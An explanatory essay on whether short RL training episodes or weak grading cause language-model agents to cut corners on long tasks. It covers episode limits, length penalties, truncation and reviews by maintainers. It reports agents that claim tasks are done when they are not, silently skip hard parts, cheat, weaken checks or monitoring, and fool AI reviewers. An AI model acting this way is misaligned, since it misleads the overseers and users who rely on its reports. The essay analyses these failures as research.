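# Training horizon versus deployment horizon in language-model agents

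## Training episodes and long deployments

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files and run commands, then chooses its next action based on the results. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

An agent might be trained entirely on fixing single bugs in software projects. In each episode, it receives a bug report and a copy of the code, works for perhaps half an hour, and submits a patch. Automated tests score the patch, and the copy of the code is discarded. A company then asks the agent to maintain a live codebase for a day, during which it will make a dozen changes that build on one another. If the first change is a hack that happens to pass the tests, the agent runs into it again that afternoon, or a human colleague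 does the following month. The agent never had to work with its own earlier patches during training.

The training horizon is the span of actions and consequences that can affect the reward in one training attempt. The deployment horizon is the span over which an agent's actions matter in real use, including later work that builds on its output. In the example, the training horizon stops at the tests, while the deployment horizon lasts as long as anyone uses the code. The difference is hardly controversial, but researchers disagree about whether it explains the careless work that agents sometimes do on long jobs.

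### How an episode trains a model

An episode is one attempt at a task, which ends when the attempt is scored. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, for example, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps. A task might be to work out from text messages what the user owes two friends for a trip, and then pay them.

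The agent receives the task and a fresh environment. It writes code, the environment runs the code and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit of 40 interactions. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. The attempt then receives a reward, which in this case was the fraction of the task's unit tests (small automated checks) that it passed. A single score given at the end for the result is called an outcome reward. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, which can be tests, another program, a model with a rubric, or a person.

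A score of 0.5 means little by itself, since the task may be easy or hard. The procedure therefore makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting state, six in this case, and compares them. The advantage of attempt k is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

A_k = R_k − (1/(K−1)) · Σ_{i≠k} R_i

Suppose the six attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The best has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, each middling one has 0.2, and each failure has −0.4. An update to the model's weights then makes the tokens (word fragments) the model wrote in the best attempt more probable and those in the failures less probable, with a cap on how far one update can go. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used related method, which Chen and colleagues describe as the same comparison divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both methods assign a single advantage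 to the whole attempt, so a careful check and a lucky guess in the same attempt are rewarded or penalised equally.

After each training episode, the environment resets and the next attempt starts from the original state. For example, in the software-repair recipe of *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the grader applies the submitted patch in a fresh container and runs the tests there.

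### Discounting and the end of the episode

Textbook reinforcement learning has another way of limiting how far ahead an agent looks. If the agent receives reward r_t at step t, its discounted return is

G = Σ γ^t · r_t = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), and this sum serves as a rough effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it comes to 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its face value; one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent.

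The training papers give little support to the idea that language-model agents neglect the future because γ is too low. Chen and colleagues maximise the expected reward of the whole attempt with no discount factor, which amounts to setting γ = 1. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do the same in *KLong*, where they train an agent to reproduce research papers. These are only two papers, but GRPO with a single outcome reward has no discount either. Discounting would also be awkward here. If each token is a step, as in Chen and colleagues' formal model, and a task takes 32,000 tokens, then γ = 0.99 would shrink the final reward by a factor of about 10^140 at the first token.

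When γ = 1, the expression 1/(1−γ) has no finite value. A consequence that affects the score counts in full however late in the episode it comes, but nothing after the last step counts. So the end of the episode is what cuts off later consequences. Heavy discounting would instead make an agent impatient within the episode. An undiscounted agent has good reason to take forty careful steps if the score depends on them, but no reason to avoid causing problems for someone who opens the file next week.

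Two design choices can reintroduce impatience. One is a length penalty, a deduction from the reward for using more tokens, steps or time; *ScienceIDE* (2026), a recipe for training agents on scientific codebases, leaves it off. The other is truncation, cutting off an episode when it reaches its limit. Its effect depends largely on how the truncated attempt is scored. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an attempt that runs out of time earns zero, so a good solution that is nearly complete earns the same as no solution. *VSearcher* (2026), on training a web-search agent, keeps over-long attempts in the comparison but leaves them out of the weight update. Liu and colleagues have a judge model score whatever code exists when time runs out.

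### Steps, tokens and human time

This literature uses three units of length: agent steps, tokens and skilled-human time. No fixed rate converts one into another. An agent step, or turn, is one model output together with the environment's response. Steps can vary in size, since in *SPROUT* (2026), a system for collecting rollouts, a single turn may contain several tool calls. Tokens measure the amount of text. Skilled-human time is how long a competent person would need for the same task, regardless of what the agent does.

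Whether a training episode reaches its limit can depend on whether the limit is set in turns or tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) caps episodes at 10 turns and 8,192 tokens. Episodes rarely reached the turn cap but often reached the token cap early in training. Clock time can also be a misleading measure of episode length. *VSearcher* allows two and a half hours for an attempt with at most 30 tool calls, because running many attempts in parallel slows each one down.

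Tokens also matter because a model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that authors conflate the number of steps a task needs, the size of the context window, and whether a system retains information from one session to the next. A task can need many steps and still fit a small window if the system discards or condenses older text. Compaction, for example, replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that work can continue.

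Compaction is one job of the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. Scaffolds differ between training and use. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes training with compaction disabled, so a model trained this way would first receive a summary in deployment. A scaffold can also determine when an agent stops. Early in an attempt, Liu and colleagues banned the tool that ends the task.

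### Published episode limits

Open recipes often state their limits in an appendix. Two more of these recipes concern software engineering. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised its turn limit between two stages of training, and *FC-SWE* (2026) gives the agent a second attempt after a failure.

| Recipe | Date | Limit on one training attempt |
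|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | early 2025 | 40 interactions |
| *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* | August 2025 | 40 turns, later 80; context of up to 131,000 tokens |
| *VSearcher* | March 2026 | 30 tool calls; 30,000 tokens; 150 minutes |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | June 2026 | 30 minutes; no cap on turns |
| *ScienceIDE* | September 2026 | 65,536 response tokens; 45 minutes |
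| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* | September 2026 | 10 turns; 8,192 tokens |
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | October 2026 | 60 turns; 65,536 tokens |
| *FC-SWE* | October 2026 | 100 interactions; 65,536 tokens; 30 minutes |

Some of these recipes already allow slightly longer episodes in use than in training. Chen and colleagues allow 40 interactions in training and 50 in evaluation. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* raises the limit from 60 turns in training to 150 in evaluation and doubles the context. Its reason for the shorter training budget is that each update needs several attempts per task, and the budget limits the compute they use. Liu and colleagues, whose full tasks can take about 12 hours, stop training attempts at a fixed timeout, such as 2 hours, and lengthen it in stages.

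These are mostly small models trained on modest budgets, with 4 billion parameters in both *ScienceIDE* and *FC-SWE*, so they are weak evidence about commercial agents. Frontier laboratories publish little about the length of their training episodes, and Chen, Wang and Qu warn that their survey under-represents industrial work that never appears as a paper. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. That assessment concerned the speed of research rather than episode length, so it is only indirect evidence of secrecy about training episodes. Anyone who attributes a commercial model's behavior to short episodes is currently guessing how long those episodes were.

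### How long agents now work

The usual measure of how difficult a task agents can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent has a predicted success rate of 50%. To estimate it, METR times skilled professionals, who are paid to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from human time. The time horizon does not directly measure how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

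*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the last with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports an estimate of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

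METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That report is third-hand and gives no error range, so "about a week" is best read as an order of magnitude.

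Figures from daily work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents do in practice. At a stricter 80 per cent success rate, he finds horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR's human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a researcher working on familiar code. Naam accepts this but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain.

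Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that its model had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a chat application. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a total of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day at OpenAI, but most researchers ran at least four agents at once, so the total does not show how long any one session lasted.

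Thirty hours is 40 to 60 times the 30 to 45 minutes that several of the open recipes allow. The comparison is rough because it sets a commercial model beside small research models. Also, a model working at several times human speed could do a couple of hours of skilled work in a 30-minute episode, though that is still much less than a week.

### The behaviours in dispute

Agents make premature completion claims, reporting that a task is finished when required parts are missing or do not work. Chen, Wang and Qu count this among the typical failures of long tasks. Agents also skip checks, or weaken them until they pass. And they make quick edits that work now but leave code hard to change later, a problem programmers call technical debt.

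There are four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. First, training episodes may be too short, since a consequence that arrives after the score cannot affect what the model learns. Second, the graders may be weak and reward work that a careful reviewer would reject, in which case longer episodes would not fix the problem. Third, agents may lack the ability to plan, test and design well over a long job, however they were trained. Fourth, the cause may lie outside the model's training, in context windows that overflow, summaries that drop an instruction, and scaffolds that end the work too soon.

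## The case that short episodes teach short-sighted work

Agents may cut corners on long jobs because doing so scored well in training, where attempts ended before the cut corners could cause problems. No single author defends this view in full. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), guesses that training rewarded agents for finishing early. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (July 2026), by the pseudonymous 1a3orn, argues that agents get no practice in giving up late in a long run. Several training papers report problems that fit the view but don't argue for it.

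Short episodes could teach short-sighted work for four reasons. Problems that appear after an episode ends don't affect the reward, length penalties favour finishing early, and truncation makes it risky to keep working. Training also lacks long tasks where the agent should stop and admit failure.

### Costs that fall after the episode

A small calculation shows how the length of an episode can decide which habit pays. Suppose a piece of code will need n changes over its life. A quick patch for the first change costs 1 unit of effort and adds 0.3 units to every later change, because someone has to work around it. A clean patch costs 2 units and adds nothing. Leaving aside the effort common to both, the quick patch costs

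1 + 0.3(n − 1)

over the n changes, against 2 for the clean one. With four changes the quick patch costs 1.9 and is still cheaper. With five it costs 2.2 and loses. An agent that trains on single bug fixes only ever meets the case n = 1, where the quick patch costs half as much. Lengthening its episodes to four linked changes would leave the quick patch ahead, so a developer who tried that and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that episode length was irrelevant.

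Discounting can produce the same preference by another route. If each later change counts for γ times the one before, the extra cost of the quick patch over an endless series of changes is

0.3(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.3γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.7 this comes to 0.7. The quick patch's discounted total is then at most 1.7, which is lower than the clean patch's however long the episode lasts. The break-even value of γ is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. At γ = 0.8 the clean patch has the lower total, but only with at least ten changes. If the agent discounts steeply enough, longer episodes therefore don't make the clean patch the better choice. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained without a discount, in which case five linked changes are enough to give the clean patch the lower total.

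The calculation assumes that effort lowers the agent's reward, which is often not the case. *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for training software agents, gives a reward of 1 if the patch fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that passed before, and 0 otherwise. A quick patch and a clean patch therefore get the same reward if both pass. Training this way doesn't encourage the agent to consider later work, but it doesn't encourage hurrying either, unless quick patches pass more often or are more likely to be finished within the time limit.

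The same problem would arise in a longer episode. If a clumsy first patch only made four later changes take more work, a pass-or-fail reward would still be 1. The agent can learn to avoid such a patch only if the patch causes a test to fail, makes the agent run out of time, or increases a length penalty.

Developers can also use short episodes without encouraging messy code, if the grader can detect such code and deduct points for the trouble it would cause later. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, rewarded coding style as well as correctness and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. In the patch example, deducting more than 1 unit for the quick patch would make the clean one the better choice even in a one-change episode.

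### Length penalties

The missing later costs explain why an agent might not bother with care. Length penalties could explain why it hurries. Developers use them to save computation and to get quick answers to easy requests. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* deducts nothing until an attempt passes a set number of steps, then deducts in proportion to the excess. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, uses a soft penalty to signal that the maximum length is near. Cursor charges for a weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns, x, according to

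C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. The charge for one more unit of work is (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as the attempt gets longer. If k were 1 and q were 0.5, the charge would start at 1 per unit and drop to 0.1 per unit by x = 99. Cursor's reasoning is that people notice an extra step more on a job of a few tool calls than on one of several hundred.

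Suppose that one more test run adds 0.02 to an agent's length penalty and raises its chance of passing from 0.90 to 0.91. The agent scores better by skipping it. A user about to put the code into service might want the same test run, since a failure could waste days of work. The penalty teaches a sensible stopping rule only for jobs where failure is about as bad, relative to an extra step, as it was in training. In long jobs failure is often worse than that, because more work depends on the result.

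Comparing attempts within a group can magnify a tiny penalty. Suppose four attempts at an easy task all pass, and the penalty leaves two short ones with 0.99 and two careful ones with 0.97. The average is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation, so the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1. Two passes and two failures would get the same advantages. *Composer 2 Technical Report* drops the division to avoid magnifying small differences between equally correct attempts.

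GRPO can also favour short attempts without a length penalty. Its usual formula divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length, so each token in a short success gets a larger weight in the update than each token in a long one. *SWE-Master* replaces that divisor with a constant for this reason.

Some recent designs adjust the pressure to keep answers short to suit the task. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the length penalty on correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines a linear penalty with a requested level of effort. After reinforcement learning, the Beam model's score on a software-engineering evaluation kept improving over a wider range of effort levels than before. A user could request high effort and get an agent that works longer before stopping. If the agent still stopped early at the highest setting, the length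 penalty would be a less likely cause.

### Truncation

An agent that might hit a limit has a reason to submit early even if the reward doesn't penalise length. Suppose its current patch has a 70 per cent chance of passing. More checking would raise that to 80 per cent but carry a 20 per cent risk of reaching the limit before submitting. If a truncated attempt scores zero, checking has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is lower than the 0.70 from submitting at once. If the grader gives unsubmitted work half credit, the expected score from checking rises to 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72, and checking becomes the better choice.

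The half-value rule comes from *SWE-Master*. Early in that training, about 20 per cent of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, with the agent sometimes writing and rewriting tests without submitting. Yet 24.3 per cent of these truncated attempts already contained a working fix, and the agent received no reward because it had carried on instead of submitting. The remedy was to submit whatever code existed at the limit, give half the reward if it worked, and show the agent after every turn how many steps remained.

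Attempts then grew longer during training. In evaluation, the model averaged about 94 turns before reinforcement learning and 111 after, with a limit of 150. So bounded episodes do not always teach an agent to stop early.

Leaving truncated attempts out of the weight update, as *VSearcher* does, has had mixed results. When *SWE-Master* tried this, the reward fell steadily and training collapsed. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small trials and kept truncated attempts in.

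Leaving out unfinished attempts also creates a bias, because the remaining attempts are the ones that finished in time. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web-browsing agents only on their successful attempts. Agents limited to five steps during training often stopped too soon when later allowed many more. Training included no length penalty, but every attempt these agents learned from had finished within five steps.

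A length limit can make a model's answers much shorter than the limit requires. *DLER* (2025) treats truncation as a simple form of length penalty, and describes a model whose answers settled at about 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token limit. Prompts that the model could already answer briefly dominated the training signal. With the prompts rebalanced, the model first shortened its answers and then gradually lengthened them to use the full budget.

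### Greenblatt's guess about early stopping

Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research draws on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large, often loosely specified tasks. He found that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, left parts of the task undone, and reported success. He thinks this looks like behaviour learned in reinforcement learning, where stopping early earned some reward or continuing carried some risk.

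A length penalty would reward an agent for finishing early. If the training scaffolds also had no compaction, or did it badly, attempts that overran the context window would be truncated and fail. An agent trained this way might hurry to finish as its window filled up, even in a product whose scaffold would have summarised the session and let it continue.

The timing is evidence for truncation, since a length penalty alone gives no reason to stop at that particular point. But Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to show the problem at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Truncation could still be responsible if the training attempts had shorter limits, or if the pressure spread to shorter lengths, as it did on a far smaller scale in *DLER*. A length penalty would explain the Opus 4.6 pattern equally well.

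Greenblatt also saw agents cite time constraints that did not exist, but this doesn't help to choose between the two. His evidence is one user's experience of unusually demanding work, and he offers the guess in passing. He blames agents' overselling mostly on poor grading of work that is hard to check.

In Cursor's training, by contrast, the model writes summaries during the episode and continues from them. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so training makes helpful summaries more likely and summaries that lose vital information less likely. Cursor reports fewer errors with this method than with compaction from a separate prompt. If agents trained this way also stopped early less often, that would support Greenblatt's guess about compaction.

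### Long tasks that cannot be solved

In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, 1a3orn tries to explain why agents cheat when they should give up. A human programmer who runs out of legitimate ideas can tell the client. An agent in training may have no simulated user to tell, in which case admitting failure earns nothing. Only continued attempts can earn a reward, so over many episodes the agent learns never to stop. As it becomes more capable, it can also exploit smaller and smaller holes in the grader.

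Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to fix a bug in a nonexistent repository, where the agent is rewarded for pointing out the problem. But an agent discovers that sort of problem almost at once. 1a3orn imagines a developer who forgets to include any task that turns out to be impossible only after 10 million tokens of work. The agent can then learn to admit that it is stuck early in a run but never late in one. Even if the model had correctly extended its willingness to admit failure from short tasks to long ones, the admission would earn no reward on the long ones, and training would gradually remove it.

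In a simple model, a few long impossible tasks could change whether an agent does better by persisting or by admitting failure. Let q be the chance that a task is impossible, given how long the agent has already worked on it, and r the chance that persistence succeeds if the task is possible. If success and a correct admission of failure each earn a reward of 1, the expected reward is q for admitting failure and (1 − q)r for persisting. With r = 0.05, admitting failure becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.048.

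If training contains no long impossible tasks, q is zero late in a run, and admitting failure is never the better choice, however small r becomes. On these numbers, it would become the better choice if about one in twenty of the tasks still unfinished at that point were impossible. A grader that the agent can fool would raise the share needed, since persistence would then sometimes be rewarded on impossible tasks too. Long impossible tasks are also expensive, because the developer pays for several full-length attempts at each one to teach the agent to report failure.

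1a3orn calls the guesses speculative and admits having no direct evidence that simulated users in training are as poor as the argument requires. The essay also makes a broader version of the argument that depends much less on episode length. Different suppliers build training environments, and they may disagree about when an agent should come back with a question or a refusal. An agent that can't satisfy them all continues with the task by default. If that is the main cause, adding long impossible tasks will help only if the suppliers also agree on what the agent should do with them.

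### Opposite failures

Length penalties and truncation should make agents stop too soon, while a lack of long impossible tasks should make them carry on too long. Blaming "short episodes" in general is therefore a weak explanation, because it can fit either failure after the fact.

Both failures can also arise in training without rewards. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained agents to imitate the opening part of a stronger model's runs. They report that agents stopped too early when trained on short openings and continued needlessly when trained on long ones. Early stopping alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent was trained with a length penalty.

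The opposing pressures can also combine. If an agent is penalized for each further step and gets no reward for admitting failure, its best option is to declare the task done, which is rewarded whenever the grader misses what is wrong. This combination should therefore produce premature claims of completion and few honest admissions of failure in the same runs. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer doubts about its own work, which fits this prediction, but weak grading would also lead to this behavior.

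To be testable, each version has to specify which change in training would alter the behaviour:

| Suspected cause | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall after the episode | Agents write cleaner code once they train on enough linked changes to pass the break-even point, with a reward that reflects the extra work | Code stays just as messy after that training |
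| Length penalty | Models that differ only in the penalty stop at different points, even with plenty of room left | A model trained without the penalty stops just as early |
| Truncation | The stopping point moves when developers change the training limit or the score for a truncated attempt | It stays put when they change either |
| No long impossible tasks | On equally hopeless tasks, admissions of failure become rarer later in a run, and a few long impossible tasks in training bring them back | Agents admit failure as readily after ten hours as after ten minutes |

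These comparisons need the same standard of grading for short and long tasks. Longer tasks are often harder to grade, so an agent that behaves worse after training on them may have learned from inaccurate scores.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* allows agents more turns in evaluation than in training, to give them room to read, verify and submit. This set-up would suit a test of whether truncated training episodes teach agents to rush. An agent that had learned to rush from the lower training limit would leave many of the extra turns unused, and training with the higher limit should lead it to use more of them. If the agent used the extra turns and still submitted broken patches, a lack of ability would be the likelier explanation.

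## The case that weak grading is to blame

If agents learned to cut corners because graders gave full marks to careless work, more hours of training with the same grading would have taught them the same habits.

In the patch example, a deduction of more than 1 unit was enough to make the clean patch better even in a one-change episode, on the assumption that the reviewer always recognises a quick one. Suppose instead that the reviewer penalises a share d of quick patches and, by mistake, a share f of clean ones. The clean patch then comes out ahead only if the deduction D satisfies

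(d − f) · D > 1

A reviewer who penalises 70 per cent of quick patches (d) and 30 per cent of clean ones (f) has to deduct more than 2.5 units. If the reviewer can't tell the two apart, d equals f and no deduction is large enough.

Automated tests can't distinguish between two patches that both pass. According to the research institute Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, relies on tests alone. Duplicated code or a misleading report doesn't affect the result.

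Weak grading can also teach an agent to hide what it left out. Suppose a task has one hard part. An agent that attempts it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Success scores 1 and a visible failure scores 0.5, so trying averages 0.8. An agent that skips the part and admits it scores 0.3. An agent that skips it and keeps quiet scores 0.3 if the grader notices and 1 if not, which averages 1 − 0.7p, where p is the chance that the grader notices. Whatever the length of the episode, keeping quiet beats trying when p is below about 0.29, and it never scores lower than admitting the omission.

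### What Greenblatt saw

Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as the best coding model in the world in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that when he asked it to reproduce a published paper and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning them. The missing parts tended to be tricky ones that a program couldn't easily check. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered right away that it hadn't.

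One of his examples shows how tests can miss this. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to an asynchronous design, which lets a program do other things while it waits, and make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed. In its report, the agent presented the leftover code as a way to keep backward compatibility.

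Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to its larger context window. But it cheated more, and on some kinds of task it did so well over half the time. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because he had started giving agents harder tasks without a clean automatic score. In one case he had an agent merge several attempts at raising a score and describe how they differed. One attempt blatantly cheated. The agent didn't flag this, though it said so immediately when he asked, and by then he had wasted time improving the merged version.

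He found that a second AI, acting as reviewer, helped but was easy to mislead. Reviewers sometimes concluded from a write-up that a project had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the kind of cheating involved. A developer who uses a model as a grader in training could have the same problem.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the general pattern apparent-success-seeking. Across many kinds of work, the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects this comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than a single coherent goal, and he doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage. His main explanation is that reinforcement learning gave poor incentives on tasks that are hard to check. The guess about truncation applies only to the early stops. He isn't sure how much of the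 problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their existing training environments.

His evidence doesn't isolate weak grading from the other causes, because the problems were worst on tasks that were large, difficult and hard to check, and these properties often go together. A smaller incident is more useful. He had an agent set up new development machines with an existing script. The script reported errors, but the agent told him the job was done. When he later asked about the faulty machines, its answer showed that it had registered the script's failure. Reporting the errors took little ability and, because the failure had already happened, no long-range planning. This is only one anecdote, but weak grading explains it better than short episodes do.

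Greenblatt says it isn't clear whether many of his other examples are problems of alignment or capability. Agents given a hard task with complicated constraints often relaxed the constraints until the result was worthless. He thinks they partly failed to understand the task and partly didn't bother to check, perhaps because training hadn't penalized this. He was also unsure why they were reluctant to test a whole program from end to end. The cause could be bad experiences with failing tests in training or poor engineering judgement. Better grading would fix the capability part of these problems only if it also taught the missing skill.

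People have told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less but is also less competent on loosely specified tasks. He suspects the two are related. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may have had relatively more training on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make them better at such work and also better at impressing a grader. The reports are secondhand and the explanation is a guess, but a developer could test it by varying the share of such tasks in training.

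Agents also oversell their work to people who work differently from him. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a Transluce analysis of real coding sessions that found high rates of agents lying about success and weakening monitoring or review. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Rogero also finds mixed results on whether more capable models exploit graders more often, so we can't assume that greater ability either fixes the problem or makes it worse.

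### Forecasts and newer models

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would virtually disappear by then. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his own were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would, and he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

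Anthropic has since replaced both models, first with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then with Opus 5 in July 2026 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and Opus 5.5 in September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and impossible ones, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which is aimed at more demanding technical work. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026).

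The audit uses simulated scenarios, so it can't show whether a forecast about Greenblatt's kind of work is right. He had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse behaved than Anthropic's evaluations led him to expect. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has declined across its production models and hypothesises that updated training environments caused this. But new environments can differ in length as well as in grading.

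Even if the problems fade by April, larger context windows or greater ability could be responsible. If early stopping vanished but overselling persisted on work that is hard to check, that would be stronger evidence of weak grading, because developers can most easily correct the faults that their graders can detect.

### What maintainers made of code that passed

Greenblatt relied on his own impressions. METR has twice compared test results with the judgement of human reviewers. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 per cent of attempts (±19 points).

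METR's staff then examined 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project as it stood. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. They called these estimates very rough. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

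The reviewers had more authority in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a given patch. It asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

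Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so that a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

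The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue at all. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 is the result that most suggests weak grading is to blame. The acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. The next step, to Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved code quality, so the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments doesn't always widen as models advance. METR considers its evidence on trends over time weak.

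METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed a small, non-random sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where this had happened. The reviews also differed from normal practice: the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised some of the human patches.

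The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. If better prompting could resolve them, that would count against the view that the agents lacked the ability.

### Why faults in short tasks matter

These jobs were small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. The agents' work ended at submission, as it would in a training episode. The maintainers found the faults by reading the patches, without attempting any later work. A grader with their judgement could have penalised the same faults at the end of a short episode.

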